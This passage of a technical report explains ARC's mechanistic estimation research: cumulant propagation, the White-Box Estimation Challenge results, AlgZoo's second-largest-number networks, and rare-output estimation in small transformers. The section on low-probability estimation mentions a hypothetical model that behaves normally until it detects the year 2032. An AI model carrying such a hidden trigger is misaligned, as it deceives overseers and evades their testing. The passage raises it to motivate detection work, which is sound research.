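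To match a sampler that draws 1/ε² points, the polynomial needs the largest degree d for which n^d is at most 1/ε². With n = 100 dimensions and time for 10,000 samples, d is 2. The difficulty was doing the calculation fast enough. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) managed this by writing the polynomials in terms of Hermite polynomials, a standard family whose members are uncorrelated under a normal distribution. It extended the method to the chance that a random assignment satisfies a random logical formula, and to the permanent of a random matrix of +1s and −1s. ARC announced these results in 2025 before publishing the details, and has since posted an account of them as problems about "expectations of random products".

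The estimator uses no explanation π. ARC left open what would happen if a learning algorithm chose the vectors, including whether such vectors would need an explanation.

### Cumulant propagation on one hidden layer

ARC's method for random neural networks is cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a normal distribution (a bell curve), and they measure how far a distribution departs from one. The method starts with the cumulants of the input distribution and works out each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's, without running the network on any input.

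A small network, again not ARC's, shows the steps. Its inputs, x₁ and x₂, are independent standard normal variables. Its two hidden units apply ReLU to a = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and b = x₁, and its output is u = ReLU(a) − 0.5·ReLU(b).

1. The inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.
2. Multiplying by the first layer's weights gives a and b a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 each. Their covariance is 0.6, because both depend on x₁.
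3. ReLU replaces negative values with 0, which raises each mean to 0.399 and lowers each variance to 0.341. The covariance falls to 0.180.
4. Multiplying by the output weights gives u a mean of 0.399 − 0.5 × 0.399 = 0.199 and a variance of 0.246.

The mean is exact apart from rounding, because a weighted sum of normal inputs is itself normal. So one hidden layer needs no approximation.

Errors appear when u goes through another ReLU. If u were normal with the mean and variance above, the average of ReLU(u) would be 0.314, but the true value is 0.261. The estimate is too high because u is far from normal. Both hidden units are off for 35% of inputs, and u is then exactly 0. In a wide random network, each unit adds up hundreds of nearly unrelated terms, so its input is much closer to normal. Third- and higher-order cumulants describe the remaining difference from a normal distribution, and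 tracking them gives a better estimate but takes more computation.

Wu and colleagues found that the obvious version of this method isn't accurate enough. ReLU isn't a polynomial, so they expand it as a series and drop the later terms, which involve high powers of the covariance between two units. For different units in a network of width n, the covariance is typically around 1/√n, so the dropped terms are tiny. But a unit's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, so they handle those terms separately. For networks without an output bias or any other offsets, they also track one extra number when the highest order is odd. Without these two adjustments, the error in their experiments stopped falling as width increased.

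### Measured gains on random networks

Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, the method beats sampling by a factor of n, the network's width, once the network is wide enough. The proof applies when the permitted squared error is at most about 1/n². They think it would extend to activation functions such as ReLU.

The factor comes from how the two methods' running times grow with n. If K is the highest order of cumulant tracked, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/n^K. At K = 2, the calculation takes about as long as n runs of the network, while a sampler would need about n² runs for the same accuracy. For n = 256, that is 256 runs versus 65,536, ignoring constant factors.

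Wu and colleagues tested their method on ReLU networks up to 256 units wide with 2 to 12 hidden layers. They compared each estimate with an average over about 17 billion samples. At width 256, their best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight layers, sampling did better than the version that tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons are based on the number of arithmetic operations. ARC's programs often take longer to run than sampling, because ARC made no serious attempt to optimise them for hardware.

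As with the half-spaces, the estimator gets only the weights, without an explanation. The theorem is about an average over random draws of those weights, so it supports the presumption the Alignment Research Center (ARC) makes when it knows of no structure. It doesn't test whether advice can describe structure that training has added. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the project to a proof by induction in which random networks are part of the base case and each step of training would be an inductive step. ARC expects the inductive step to be much harder.

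### The estimation challenge

The base case is also unfinished, because the methods fail in deep networks. In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd opened a public competition to improve them, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. Contestants submit a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average output of each unit in the last layer. The program has a fixed limit on arithmetic operations, and the score rewards accuracy and using fewer operations. According to AIcrowd, the prizes total $100,000, and contestants may use any method, including sampling.

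Phase 1 used networks with 256 units per layer and 32 layers. *A technique census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) is the fullest public account, written by a contestant who used a language model to help digest the contestants' write-ups. In the results it collects, the advantage of ARC's third-order method fell from a factor of 46 at depth 4 to 1.3 at depth 32, where the method was also unstable. The fourth-order method ran out of memory. Simpler versions that track only means and variances had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. One contestant traced this to how the weights are scaled, which passes an error in the mean to the next layer at full size, so errors from all 32 layers accumulate.

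The best published methods were refined kinds of sampling. Two teams independently replaced random inputs with the same set of 66,048 evenly spread directions. Another team used an analytic estimate for a middle layer to correct a sampler's result, which reduced the error by a factor of about 2.4.

The contestants at the top of the leaderboard published nothing, and their method remained unidentified in the census. Their squared errors were in the low billionths, around a hundred times smaller than the best in any write-up. We therefore can't infer from sampling's lead among published entries whether the best known method for deep networks is mechanistic. That lead does show that ARC's published algorithms don't yet match sampling in every random network, and random networks are the easiest setting for the MSP. The principle could still be true, since it requires only that a suitable estimator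 exist.

The second phase should suit cumulant methods better. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the new networks are 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, and submissions are open until 17 October 2026. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their method's squared error grows at most like (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width and K is the order of the method. L/n fell from 1/8 in Phase 1 to about 1/64 in Phase 2, which makes the conjectured bound about 500 times lower at third order. AIcrowd will decide the final ranking by running each team's chosen program on unseen networks.

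Even complete success here would cover only networks with random weights. ARC is betting that methods for random networks can later be adapted to follow each step of training.

### A trained second layer

Wu and colleagues ran one small experiment in which weights changed while the estimator was in use. They trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, both with four hidden layers. Ordinary training uses sampled inputs to estimate the difference between the two networks' outputs. Wu and colleagues instead estimated it by cumulant propagation and applied gradient descent to that estimate.

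The smaller network learned to imitate the teacher, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. The paper suggests this may be because its estimates are reliable only for random weights, and the weights were no longer random once training began.

ARC has studied trained weights directly in a two-layer network with n₀ inputs, a very wide hidden layer of n₁ units and a single output. The first layer's weights W are random and fixed. The second layer's weights v can take any values, including those found by gradient descent. The estimator has to match sampling for every v, on average over W, and may use an explanation of v.

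Low-order cumulants are no longer enough, because training can produce a v for which the most important cumulants are of high order. For example (the example is not ARC's), a network might learn to multiply three of its inputs, so that the value reaching the output unit is x₁x₂x₃. (This requires a hidden activation function other than plain ReLU.) With standard normal inputs, this value has mean 0, variance 1 and third cumulant 0, the same as a standard normal distribution, but its fourth cumulant is 24 instead of 0. If the output unit applies ReLU, an estimator that stops at the third order gives an average output of 0.399, while the true average is 0.254.

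ARC solves this by describing the function, not just its low-order cumulants. The value reaching the output unit, f(x), is close to a polynomial in the inputs. ARC writes this polynomial in terms of Hermite polynomials and collects the coefficients of each degree d into a d-dimensional table of numbers, or tensor, called ש_d. These tensors are the advice π. If the network has learned x₁x₂x₃, the only nonzero entries are the six in ש₃ that stand for this product, so what the network has learned can be read directly from the advice.

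When the hidden layer is wide enough, π has room for all the tensors the estimator needs. For example, a polynomial of degree 12 in ten variables has 646,646 coefficients, so for a network with ten inputs and a million hidden units, π could store all of them in fewer numbers than v contains.

For the train-and-explain version, an explaining algorithm has to produce the tensors from a training transcript in time proportional to the transcript's length. ARC believes the algorithm can learn them alongside gradient descent. This is plausible because f is a weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs, with v as the weights. Every coefficient of f is a weighted sum with the same weights, so an update to v changes the coefficients by an amount that depends only on that update. Calculating the change exactly would mean going through every hidden unit for every coefficient. But the first layer is random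 and very wide, so the sum over hidden units should be close to an average that the algorithm can calculate from the training example.

The estimator must then calculate the average output from the tensors, a step ARC had only partly solved in 2025. The variance of f is easy to calculate because it is a weighted sum of the squares of the coefficients. Higher cumulants are infinite sums whose terms multiply many copies of the tensors. If the hidden layer is enormously wider than the input, there is enough time to add up the necessary terms by brute force. For a hidden layer that is large but not enormous, ARC was looking for faster ways to calculate the terms and for a test of which ones the estimator could safely ignore.

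The two-layer case is more relevant to trained networks than ARC's work on random networks, because here training creates structure and π records it. But ARC has announced the result only in outline. The setting also avoids a major difficulty by keeping the first layer fixed. If training changed W too, the hidden units would no longer be a random collection, and the shortcut of averaging over them would fail.

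The Alignment Research Center (ARC) doesn't report a full solution in its 2026 publications, and its post on random networks still describes the trained case as work to be done. ARC suspects that advice could identify which high-order cumulants to track, and that an algorithm could update this advice after each gradient step. As an alternative, it mentions using a compressed description of the weights as π, but it doesn't think this works quite as stated, because a network might begin by scrambling its own weights with a function that is hard to reverse. The estimator might then need a compressed description of the scrambled result instead.

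### Finding the second-largest number

People have fully explained a few networks whose weights were all set by training, but only very small ones. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. Of these, ARC has spent longest on the recurrent networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest.

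| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | ARC's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Complete, and far cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less complete, and roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial, with no competitive estimate |

With two numbers, the second largest is the smaller one. ARC built a perfect version of the 10-parameter network by hand, which shows how the network works. After the second input, one of its two hidden units holds ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and the other holds ReLU(x₀ − x₁). Subtracting the second unit from the first gives x₁ − x₀, and the sign of that difference determines which number is smaller.

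The trained network does nearly the same, but its weights are slightly off. In the regions where this matters, it compares x₀ and x₁ with coefficients that agree only to about 1 part in 2,048, so it gives the wrong answer when x₀ and x₁ are almost equal. ARC used this mismatch to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. The calculation took a handful of operations, whereas estimating the rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

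ARC also has a stricter test, called surprise accounting, in which it counts the bits of coincidence an explanation relies on and compares the total with the bits of selection that training applied. For the 10-parameter network, checking the signs and sizes of the weights uses 14 bits, comparing coefficients in four regions uses 4, and the two near-equalities use about 22. ARC thinks the total of 40 bits plausibly matches what training had to select, so it considers the network fully understood.

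This analysis goes through every region where the network is linear. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the method quickly becomes impractical. For the 32-parameter network, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries in the weights.

In the 432-parameter network, ARC looked for meaningful quantities in the 16 hidden units. One unit approximately stores the largest number seen before the latest one, starting from zero, and another stores how much the latest number has raised that maximum. Three more compare the latest number with a maximum, and in two cases the maximum leaves out one earlier number. Leaving out a number is useful because it changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the new maximum is the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to build by hand a network with 22 hidden units that is 99% accurate.

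But most of the other 11 units in the trained network have dense connections that ARC couldn't match to anything in its own design. ARC also didn't work out how the errors in its approximate descriptions add up. It therefore has only a partial account of how the network works, from which it can't deduce the network's 95.3% accuracy.

Sampling is hard to match here because running the network takes so little compute. One run takes about 2,900 multiplications, by a rough count that is not from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Sampling 10,000 runs therefore takes 29 million multiplications, and the resulting estimate of the accuracy will typically be within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC says it would consider a mechanistic method that matched this performance a major research breakthrough. It has posed the problem as a public challenge, and asks for a method that works on average over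 noisy versions of the network, since an estimate for one network could be right by chance.

None of ARC's results for random networks applies directly to this network, because they are for wide networks with separate random weights in each layer. This network has 16 hidden units and reuses its weights ten times. ARC had already predicted in *Competing with sampling* that recurrent networks would be much harder, even with random weights, because reusing weights allows interesting structure to arise by chance.

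The failure at 432 parameters is some evidence against the view that every surprising property has a usable explanation. The task is pure computation on random numbers, so ARC had no facts about the world to take as given. However, people did this analysis, and they worked from the finished weights. ARC calls it fairly traditional interpretability and a warm-up for its real approach, which would be algorithmic. An explainer that followed training might find structure they missed, but ARC hasn't shown that it would.

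The smaller successes are weak evidence for the same reason. They show that two trained networks have explanations, but people found those explanations by hand, with far more effort than training the networks took. Winer later admitted on behalf of the Alignment Research Center that it doesn't fully understand any non-trivial case of turning structure into advice, so Winer evidently doesn't count the 10- and 32-parameter networks as such cases.

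### Rare outputs of small transformers

The trained networks closest to real language models in ARC's work are transformers with one to four layers. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes his team's attempts to estimate the probability of outputs from these models that are too rare to appear in a random sample. Hilton wanted these estimates because a rare failure could become much more common once people use a model in new conditions. For example, a model might behave normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

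The team compared white-box methods with importance sampling. The white-box methods model the network's internal activations and extrapolate to estimate how often the rare output would occur. Importance sampling runs the network on inputs chosen to make the rare output more common, then corrects for that choice.

A simple example, not from the talk, shows how effective the correction can be. A standard normal variable exceeds 5 about once in 3.5 million draws, so 10,000 ordinary draws would almost certainly miss it. If the draws come instead from a bell curve centred at 5, about half of them exceed 5. Each of these is then weighted down to reflect its true probability, and 10,000 draws typically give an estimate within about 2.4% of the true value.

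Importance sampling gave better estimates than the white-box methods on the small transformers. This counts against the idea that looking inside a network is the best way to estimate rare events. It is weaker evidence about the MSP, because the white-box methods had no explanation of what the networks had learned. Importance sampling has to find inputs that lead towards the rare output, and Hilton argued that white-box methods are still more promising for cases like the model that waits for 2032, where a search over inputs may never find the trigger.

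White-box estimates have since improved, but on random networks. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of a four-layer network so that each output was 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, which made the average output a small probability. Their third-order cumulant method used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. When the probability of a 1 was around two in a million, that many samples would include no 1s about 99% of the time, while the cumulant estimate was typically within 30% of the true probability. The method still beat the alternatives they tested at probabilities as low as about one in 50 million.

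ARC wants this kind of estimate for catastrophes, and the advantage over sampling grows as the event becomes rarer. But those networks had random weights, so the result doesn't reverse the earlier comparison on transformers trained on text.
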